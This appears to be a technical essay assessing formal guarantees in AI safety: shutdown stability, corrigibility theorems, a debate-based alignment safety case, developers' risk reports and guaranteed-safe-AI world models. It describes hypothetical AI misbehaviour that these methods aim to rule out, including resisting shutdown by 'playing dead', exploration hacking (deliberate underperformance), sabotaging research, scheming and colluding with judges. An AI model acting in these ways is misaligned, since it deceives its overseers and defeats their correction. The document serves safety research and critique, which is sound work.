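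The negative results still show that a low average error alone can't support a safety case's subclaim about how the trained policy behaves. The developer also needs evidence that the data cover the states the policy reaches, or tests of the policy itself.

### Shutdown in a slightly different environment

Errors can come from a mistaken model of the environment as well as from learned values. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that one safety property degrades gradually when the environment changes a little. They model shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it enters them. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best one reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average. Then there is a distance δ such that, in any environment closer than δ to the original, every policy within ε/2 of the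 best one reaches shutdown in at most *N* + 1 steps on average.

The distance between two environments depends on how much their rewards differ and on how much the states their actions lead to differ in turn. The theorem also allows for some learning error, because it covers policies that are only nearly optimal. By Singh and Yee's bound, an agent that acts greedily on estimated state values qualifies if 2γ*e*/(1 − γ) is below ε/2, where *e* is the worst-case error in those estimates. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, *e* must be below about 0.0025.

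The theorem also needs the premise that no state outside the shutdown set closely resembles the states inside it. Gunter and colleagues show why with an example they call "playing dead". They add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, but from which the agent can escape with a small probability at each step. However small this change to the environment is, no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down. For a real system, this premise would need its own evidence. For example, an operator would have to rule out a standby mode that looks like "off" on the control panel.

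Gunter and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. The distance δ may be too small to cover any change of practical interest. Calculating the distance takes a lot of computation, and for two warehouses with 1.44 million states each, their worst-case formula gives more than 10³² steps. The agent may resist shutdown for a while before it complies. A small chance of shutdown at every step is enough to satisfy the definition in any environment, but few people would accept that as a solution to AI safety.

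They also consider it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build a nearly optimal agent for real-world goals, so their second theorem concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model that has finished training. It treats the model's inputs as points in a space and limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as deployment inputs move away from test inputs. The theorem needs no reward function, but the shift it permits may also be too small to be practical.

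### A theorem about corrigibility

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a corrigible agent as one that will not resist attempts by authorised parties to alter its goals and constraints, and proves that a safety layer can make an agent corrigible in many "non-hostile universes". Soares and colleagues had set out five requirements for corrigibility in 2015: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't press it itself, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

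Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent meant to satisfy all five. It plays a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees the whole situation. In each round it can act without permission, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off, and it can send the human a message. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
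2. Switch access is 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and falls as low as −1 if it changes that chance.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything in the message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is 0 if the agent leaves a chosen set of other measures unchanged, and falls as low as −1 if it disturbs them.
5. Task utility lies between −*B* and *B*.

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps between them to keep a gain on the task from making up for disobedience, a lie or a side effect. Theorem 1 establishes that, with exact utilities and a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, tells the truth and has no measured impact. An agent whose largest reward is for waiting will unsurprisingly wait, but the proof has to show that nothing else in the sum can outweigh that reward.

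The proof published in July 2025 also relies on an assumption not listed in the theorem, that the agent can always send a truthful message that leads to zero impact. No such message exists if the approved task itself disturbs one of the measures. In the workshop version of February 2026, Nayebi suggests measuring whether the off switch can still be reached and whether the agent's values are unchanged. Ordinary tasks should affect neither, so these measures make the assumption much easier to satisfy.

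### One round with learned utilities

Theorem 2 allows for two errors. The model error is the largest gap, over all possible histories of the round, between the learned total utility and the true one. The control error is the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy in true utility. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a measured impact is then at most

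(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (control error + 4 × model error)

The three margins are:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅
- Δ₃ = |*c*_min|α₄ − 2*B*α₅

Here *c*_min is the penalty for the smallest nonzero impact, and Δ₁ is the least utility the agent gains by waiting instead of acting or switching itself off. An agent that fails to wait with probability *p* therefore loses at least *p*Δ₁. Its total loss can't exceed the permitted error, so *p* is at most the permitted error divided by Δ₁. The same reasoning for lies and side effects gives the other two terms.

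With weights of 2.2, 1.02, 1.01 and 1, a negligible fifth weight and *c*_min = −1, the margins are 1.38, 1.02 and 1, so the failure probability is at most about 2.7 times the total error. A total error of 0.001 limits it to 0.27%, a usable bound. But the bound is sensitive to *c*_min, the smallest impact. If *c*_min were −0.01 instead of −1, the factor would rise from 2.7 to about 102.

The control error is already measured against the true utility, so the argument works without the model error, which only loosens the bound. But a planner can only optimise the utility it has learned. If it comes within *h* of the best learned utility and the model error is *m*, it comes within *h* + 2*m* of the best true utility, and the factor of 2.7 applies to that sum. The *h* + 2*m* bound holds only if *m* is a worst-case error.

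In the abstract, Nayebi writes instead that the result holds when each utility is learned to "mean-squared error ε". The bound can be false when ε is an average error. Suppose one training example in a million includes both acting without approval and a certain phrase in the message, and the learned utility overrates this combination by 10 points. With the weights above, the agent prefers this combination to waiting. Since the agent chooses its own messages, it can use the phrase every time and fail with probability 1. The mean squared error is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001. A reader who put that number into the theorem as the model error, with no control error, would conclude that the agent fails about 0.1% of the time.

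Theorem 2 also covers whether the agent benefits people on balance. It assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average. If *B* is 1 and the task is worth 0.5 on average when nothing goes wrong, the benefit stays positive as long as the error is below about 0.12.

### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to *T* rounds but requires much stronger assumptions. A change in one round can alter everything that follows, so the proof requires the gain from behaving well now to exceed the most the agent could lose later. Each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅.

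This severely restricts the discount factor γ. The third margin is at most α₄, and the weights sum to more than 4α₄ because each of the first three is larger than α₄. So α₄ must exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The first margin must satisfy the condition too, which requires α₁ to be at least about twice α₄ and lowers the limit on γ to 1/11. At γ = 1/11, all future rounds together count for a tenth as much as the present one. The theorem therefore covers only agents that take almost no account of the future, whereas reinforcement learning often uses discount factors such as 0.99.

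In the July 2025 appendix, Nayebi gives the limit as 1/3 for *c*_min = −1. The calculation raises only α₄, but the three larger weights have to rise with it, and all four add to what the agent could lose later. For larger discount factors γ, the appendix recommends clipping the rewards. If clipping keeps each round's reward between −*c* and *c*, the agent can gain at most 2*c* from good behaviour in one round but can lose up to 2*c*γ/(1 − γ) in later rounds. So the condition still fails for every γ of 1/2 or more.

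One step of the July 2025 proof is wrong as written but easy to repair. It subtracts the full possible later loss from the gain, but the proof then uses that loss multiplied by the probability of misbehaving. The multiplication is valid because the corrected and original policies differ only when the agent would have misbehaved. With this repair, the bound on the failure probability follows.

The bound itself grows very quickly with the number of rounds. It multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … , with one term for each round. An agent with a small γ loses almost nothing by misbehaving late, so a small total loss reveals little about its conduct in late rounds. With the same weights as before and γ = 0.05, the figures are:

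| Rounds | Factor on the error | Error needed for a failure probability of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 117 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 0.000004 |
| 5 | 940,000 | 0.00000001 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The error in the last row is close to the rounding error of ordinary double-precision arithmetic. A different discount factor doesn't help much, because the margins keep 1/γ above 11. With α₄ set to 1, the factor for ten rounds is always more than 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, so the theorem is usable for two or three rounds but vacuous for a conversation of ordinary length.

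One of Theorem 3's two further parts concerns a "control meter" that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when people have lost control. If the agent commits none of the listed failures over *T* rounds, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For ten rounds and a level just below 1, this is about 95%, so the bound excludes very little. The meter's definition is also inconsistent, because Nayebi places it between 0 and 1 but the formula caps it only at 1. If the formula also had a floor at 0, random noise could only push a meter at 0 upwards, and the argument that the meter never rises on average would fail.

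The other part concerns net human benefit, measured against immediate shutdown. Nayebi notes that the condition is "non-vacuous" when *g*, the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure, is at least *B*. But *B* is the highest value that task utility can take, so the permitted error is zero when *g* equals *B* and negative when *g* is lower. The multi-round theorem therefore never guarantees net benefit for an agent with any error, although the abstract presents this benefit as part of the result. This is because the proof allows shutdown to be worth as much as *B* in every round. With a separate premise that shutdown is worth less than *g*, the same argument would permit some error.

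Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. For a limited number of steps, the paper offers an efficient check that is supposed to identify agents with exactly zero probability of a violation. In the July 2025 proof, the check runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated probability is below a quarter, so an agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten would normally pass. Sampling can separate agents that never fail from agents that fail often, but it cannot show that a probability is zero.

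### The stated limitations and the revision

Nayebi lists four limitations in the first version. The available signals for honesty and low impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that run for hours would need richer data. The impact measure does not yet handle some kinds of action involved in robotics and code generation. The guarantees still need to be connected to policy requirements such as audit trails. The proofs also assume fixed gaps between the weights. Nayebi suggests enlarging these gaps as γ approaches 1, but the calculation above shows that this can't make Theorem 3 hold, because larger gaps also increase the possible later loss.

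In the July 2025 abstract, Nayebi called the work the "first implementable framework for corrigibility". The November 2025 revision changed this to "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", which specifies the setting and drops the claim that the agent can be built. The workshop version adds that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs", whereas the first version listed a ready method for estimating each utility on existing language models. These changes are improvements, but "complete" is hard to reconcile with a multi-round theorem that requires a discount factor below 1/11. The workshop version keeps the same premises and formulas in Theorems 2 and 3, and its abstract still refers to mean squared error.

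## How one safety case uses theorems: training by debate

A developer who cites a theorem like Nayebi's still has to build a safety case around it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute outline such a case. A sketch argues for the safety of a hypothetical system in order to find out which evidence is missing. They describe theirs as the first whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results. They say the argument is not strong with current techniques, but the sketch shows where a theorem would go and what else the case would need.

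The imagined system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send a question into a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works there for about 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The sketch concentrates on sabotage. The agent could fake data or plant a false conclusion in a paper that may be too hard for people to check.

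### How debate works

Debate trains AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater, Alice, wrote the change. The other, Bob, objects that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a single step, which calls a library. The judge now only has to check how one version of the library behaves.

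The debaters follow only one branch of the argument, so a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a branch that nobody knows to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose *x* is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that *x* is itself prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that *x* is not prime, so they know at least one of the ten subclaims is false. Bob would have to factor *x* to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough.

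Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, here about 90%, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. This repeats until a human judges the last small claim. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other. Since she doesn't know where the factors are either, she cannot expect to gain much by challenging his 90% estimates.

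### Four claims

The sketch's argument has four main claims, and each of them mixes mathematics with other kinds of support:

| Claim | What a theorem supports | What is left to tests, judgement or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Good debaters exist that need only limited computing power | Training finds them, and neither debater holds back |
| At such an equilibrium, the system is mostly correct | Debate nearly reproduces a much longer procedure | The longer procedure gives true answers, even with small errors in it |
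| The error rate does not drift in deployment | A bound on the total loss under continual retraining | The training signal is right, and one decision can do little harm |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Arithmetic on the number of errors | How many errors sabotage would need, and how they cluster |

### Finding the equilibrium

At a local equilibrium, neither debater can do better by slightly changing its own policy, and at a global one, neither can do better by any change to it. A proof would show that a suitable pair of debaters exists and that Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. Flat training curves would show that training has stopped making progress, but the developer still has to argue that it stopped at a suitable pair.

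For part of this step, Buhl and colleagues cite a result about tabular Stackelberg games. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. The game is tabular if one can list all the strategies and their payoffs in a table. Suppose Alice leads and has three strategies to choose from, and Bob has two replies, so the table has six entries. A computer looks up Bob's best reply to each of Alice's strategies, then picks the strategy that gives Alice the highest payoff. It reads each entry once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the table.

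The table for a real debate would be enormous, because a strategy here is a complete policy that fixes what to say in every debate on every question. A debater that only answered yes or no to 100 questions would have 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the number of possible settings has 4.8 million digits. An algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of such a table is useless. Gradient descent starts from one setting of the weights and moves in small steps, rather than searching the table.

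Buhl and colleagues note that their game is not tabular and call the result "weak evidence". Even this seems generous, because the result removes the worry that equilibria might be hard to compute even with every strategy listed, but doesn't show whether a network will find one. They also note that a model may know something from long experience but need a very large tree of arguments to establish it by deduction, which is a reason to expect trouble.

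The sketch and the theorem also use different kinds of equilibrium. In the sketch's kind, neither debater can gain by switching policies. In the kind used by the theorem about prover-estimator debate, a leader commits first and a follower replies. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any pair of policies that meets the sketch's definition also meets the theorem's. But a leader-follower equilibrium can exist when the other kind does not. Suppose Alice and Bob each lay down a coin, and Bob wins if the two match. If Alice must commit first, her choice of heads and Bob's reply of heads are an equilibrium. If she may change her mind, she switches to tails, Bob follows, and they never settle. Training both debaters at once could cycle in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always trains against something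 close to his best reply.

### The missing exploration guarantee

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. A debater could therefore hide an excellent counterargument from people by never using it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. The training curves would flatten just as they do at a real equilibrium. If a debater uses the counterargument once in a billion debates, there is a 1% chance that it appears in ten million debates.

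The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not giving up a large reward by leaving some strategies untried. Despite the name, this evidence need not be a theorem, and nobody yet knows how to obtain it. One idea is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and see whether her reward falls. This could reveal good replies that Bob had missed, but if Bob was holding back, he might continue to. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a rough lower limit on how much reward a good debater should find. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods for looking inside networks will be needed.

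They are optimistic about this line of research because it doesn't require them to define scheming. They only have to ask whether the model is getting less reward than it could, which is a much more precise question, though the answer helps only if the model is rewarded for the right behavior.

The evidence box next to this one in their diagram is blank. It should contain reasons to think that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, a claim they describe as "mostly a hunch". Gradient descent might instead get stuck in a poor local solution, and they have no good evidence against that. A model might also use its knowledge of the training process to manipulate how training changes it, but they assume a slightly superhuman system could not do this.

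### From winning debates to being right

The second claim is that debaters at equilibrium mostly give correct answers. The method is for questions that people cannot judge, so the sketch compares these answers with those of a procedure that is far too large to run. The procedure splits every claim into subclaims, level by level, and human judges, or a model that imitates them, assess every claim at the bottom level. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, one question takes a million judgements. A theorem would show that a debate along one branch gives nearly the same answer as the full procedure.

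No theorem shows that the resource-intensive procedure finds the truth. Researchers may know from experience that an experiment will fail but be unable to prove it step by step. A debater could also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and no judge would notice, because each sees only one final claim. Some debate protocols penalize such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

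The human judges are another weak point. Their random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but biases they share will not. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in mathematics, where people's judgements can be compared with known answers, but say the results may not carry over to other subjects. The model that imitates the judges could also misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

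Finally, training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so debate reproduces the long procedure with small errors in its probabilities. The safety case therefore depends on stability, the premise that these errors do not change the answer. Buhl and colleagues were unsure how to support this premise and left a second evidence box blank.

### The low-stakes bound

To support the third claim, the developers continue training during deployment. Debate scores every answer and action, and the developers retrain the models after every *k* decisions. A regret bound, which limits the total loss compared with an aligned system, gives this plan some mathematical support. Let *v* be the most that a single decision can cost, and *T* the number of decisions. If the training signal is perfect, the total loss grows no faster than *vk*√*T*. If the system at equilibrium still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases,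 the bound becomes

*vk*√*T* + *v*ε′*T*

up to a constant factor. With *k* = 10, an error rate of 1% and a constant of 1, each term is 10,000*v* after a million decisions. After a hundred million, the first term is 100,000*v* and the second is a million *v*. Retraining makes the first term negligible per decision, but the average loss never falls below a hundredth of *v*.

The bound therefore helps only if *v* is small. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, *v* is the harm from that catastrophe, and a limit of 20,000 catastrophes gives no useful assurance. Isolating the data centre and resetting it regularly keep *v* small, but a developer has to show by other means that these measures work. Bounds of this form come from online learning theory, and the usual proofs also assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which is not true of a neural network's loss.

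For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as bad as it could be. They argue that successful sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent will take fewer than that in one run. Security experts would have to estimate *Z*. For added protection, a separate checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. The agent could still accumulate true but misleading statements over many papers.

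The calculation depends heavily on how errors cluster. A run of 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% has ten expected errors. If sabotage needs 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is below one in a million. But an agent that makes no errors in two runs out of three and 30 errors in the third also has an error rate of 1%. A developer who knows only the average can therefore conclude only that sabotage succeeds in at most one run in three. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would require an error rate of 0.003%.

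Buhl and colleagues require the runs to be isolated so that the agent cannot combine errors from several of them. Isolation doesn't stop an agent that chooses at random when to sabotage, because it needs no coordination between runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth claims both fail in high-stakes settings, where a few errors are enough for disaster.

### The theorem behind the second claim

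Prover-estimator debate was still forthcoming when the sketch appeared in May 2025, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in June. Their main theorem depends on how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims, which is measured in the corrected version by a number ρ. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, his probability for the main claim is off by at most ρε. If the main claim needs a majority of its subclaims to be true, and two thirds of them are, ρ is 4. If it needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 99, because one hidden mistake would overturn it.

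The theorem has two halves, for a debate with *d* levels:

- Completeness. Suppose that, for all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and that the argument is stable for all but a fraction γ. If she is honest, she earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, however powerful Bob is.
- Soundness. Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob with limited extra computing power who holds her average reward to her share of correct answers divided by ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small number η.

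With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest Alice who can answer everything earns at least 1/4,096. An Alice who is right nine times out of ten earns at most nine tenths of that, plus η, so honesty earns more as long as η is small enough. Together, the two halves imply that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate leader-follower equilibrium, where ε is now a small bound on the theorem's other errors.

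The proof of soundness shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with an algorithm that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of at least 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and more than 10⁵⁹ for 99. A much smaller Bob may do just as well, but this theorem doesn't show that one would.

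Only the first half of the theorem requires stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If a correct argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by slightly altering many probabilities, and an honest Alice misses out on her reward. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability, because soundness does not depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers check Alice's average reward, which will fall below the known threshold if training has failed.

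This is correct about the theorem, but the sketch's second claim does assume stability, because it concerns what happens at equilibrium and that result uses both halves. A developer who drops that assumption has to rely on Alice's reward instead. Her reward is informative only if she earned it against a strong Bob, so the developer again needs the missing exploration guarantee. The reward is also hard to measure precisely enough. In the example above, the difference in reward between perfect honesty and 90% honesty is about 0.00002. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, the developer needs nearly 17 million debates before the standard error is as small as that difference.

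Buhl and colleagues also expected the protocol to return no answer to unstable questions. In the published version, Alice always answers, and a low average reward doesn't show which questions were unstable. One method makes unstable arguments stable by taking a vote among many pieces of evidence for each judgement. But the pieces of evidence must be independent, because a claim would pass the vote if twenty papers supported it with the same faulty data set. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that safety under this method depends on that independence, which the protocol doesn't check.

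### The error in the theorem

In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in earlier versions had an error. They had defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The correct definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. Three researchers who later became Brown-Cohen's co-authors found and fixed the error.

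For example, suppose nine subclaims are all true and Alice needs a majority. Bob says there is a 99% chance that all nine are true and a 1% chance that all nine are false. Each marginal probability is off by 1%, and so is his probability for the main claim. The old definition didn't cover this lie, because it applied only when every conditional probability was nearly right. One of Bob's is completely wrong, because he gives the second subclaim no chance of being true if the first is false. But Alice encounters that probability in only one debate out of a hundred, and in the others she finds no error larger than 1%.

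The earlier theorem set ρ to 1/2, so an error in the main claim had to come from an error at least twice as large in some subclaim. Under the corrected definition, ρ can never be below 1, because Bob can always lie about several subclaims together. Errors therefore need not grow on the way down to the human judge, so the rewards had to change. The probability of a correct answer at equilibrium changed only from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε.

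In the safety case sketch, the error affects the proof that debate nearly reproduces the long procedure and the proof that suitable debaters exist, which relied partly on completeness. The box for stability is still blank, but a different premise now belongs there. A developer who had gathered evidence of stability in the old sense would have measured the wrong thing. The soundness half never relied on stability, so only its constants change.

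The rest of the sketch doesn't depend on the definition, except that the fourth claim uses the second claim's error rate, which changes slightly. The exploration guarantee, the quality of the human judges, the retraining and the estimate of *Z* are as uncertain as they were before the correction.

### A protocol with a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for every question. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ, and Alice loses at once if it is too high. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

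Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a question support her, when fewer than half do. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts in her favour. If Bob picks one of these at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. After five levels, the chance is still at least one in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions raise it to 99%. If the tree branches into 99 papers at each level, searching all of it would take 9.5 billion judgements.

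This protocol would simplify the sketch's first claim. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Bob's part is a fixed calculation, so training doesn't have to find his strategy. The developer could leave out the weak evidence from tabular games. Individual unstable arguments also become visible, because Alice loses when she makes one. But training still has to find an Alice who can break difficult questions into honest and stable arguments, and she could be exploration hacking. A lie may also go undetected in 1,023 of 1,024 debates, so training on single debates would rarely punish it.

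Li and colleagues prove that this requirement is close to unavoidable. If a protocol can only question human judges, without using any knowledge of how they reach their answers, the number of judgements it needs grows at least as fast as ρ^*d*. In the example, 99% reliability takes about 1,000 judgements. In both this theorem and the one for prover-estimator debate, the judge's answer to a final claim is correct by definition, so neither theorem covers errors that all the judges share.

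### What developers' published safety arguments rest on

No AI developer appears to have published a safety case that rests on a theorem about training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies rely on evaluations, information security, deployment safeguards and accountability.

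Anthropic's reports address nearly the same danger as the debate sketch, a model that sabotages work inside the company. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) described the kind of evidence it expected to need for later, more capable models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, relies on experience with earlier models, training incentives, tests of the model's alignment, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, again cites earlier models, training incentives and an alignment assessment. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview adds the monitoring of training and tests of whether the model can keep secrets. If a company trained its models by debate, a theorem about debate would fit under training incentives.

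In its safety case for one of its models, Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot scheme. The evidence is five tests of whether the model can get round oversight and eleven of whether it can reason about its own situation. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found important concerns. Such reviews matter because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, none of the alignment safety case research they list has gone through formal peer review.

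METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report on Opus 4.6 generally presents its evidence clearly. But it concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section does not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

Arguments from tests also have premises, and some have turned out to be false. Three days after publishing the update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to say that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more serious case, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Filters that should stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months, so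 the filters' test results did not apply to those conversations.

Tests before release can also miss behaviour that appears later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only once Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because the newest models score so highly on its best task-based evaluations that the results no longer show how capable they are.

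## Guarantees that hold relative to a model of the world

The hardest premises in the debate safety case concern training, namely whether it finds the right debaters and whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Other researchers want to leave training out of the proof and check what the system does against a mathematical description of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". These approaches add three components to the AI. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

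Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second down an open aisle, detects people at five metres and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. During the two seconds the robot needs to stop, it travels two metres and a person can cover at most three, so it stops just in time whichever way the person walks.

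This is a yes-or-no proof. The world model assigns no probabilities to people's movements, and the verifier has to check every movement the model allows. A guarantee can also bound a probability. If the sensors miss a person in at most one encounter in a million, the probability of a collision in a thousand encounters is at most one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some asymptotic guarantees.

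### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
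| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
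| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

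The framework calls for a verifier at Level 8 or above. A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level for another. If a Level 10 proof is about a Level 1 simulator, people can read the proof, but nobody understands the simulator. A developer can also mix levels within a system, for example by modelling the sensors rigorously and the people loosely.

The argument from such a proof to a safe system needs four premises:

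1. The world model allows for everything that could really happen and that matters to the specification.
2. Whatever meets the specification is acceptably safe.
3. The system meets the specification in the world model.
4. The system in use is the one that the verifier checked.

The verifier establishes only the third.

### The accuracy of the world model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit") because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers verified that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but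 they proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a short circuit.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every model is imperfect, but argues that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The warehouse model is imprecise in the same way because it doesn't predict where anyone will walk.

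If somebody jogs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, they cover six metres while it brakes, and the proof no longer applies. The company can keep the model sound by widening it to include joggers, but then the robot may drive at only about 1.4 metres per second. If the model includes a forklift at 6 metres per second, the limit falls to about 0.8. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That is too strong for a warehouse, where the proof can cover a wider model if the robot drives more slowly, but it is much more plausible for a system that talks to people. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, and she already concedes in the post that the approach does not suit chatbots. She recommends it for well-understood domains not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such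 as electrical grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

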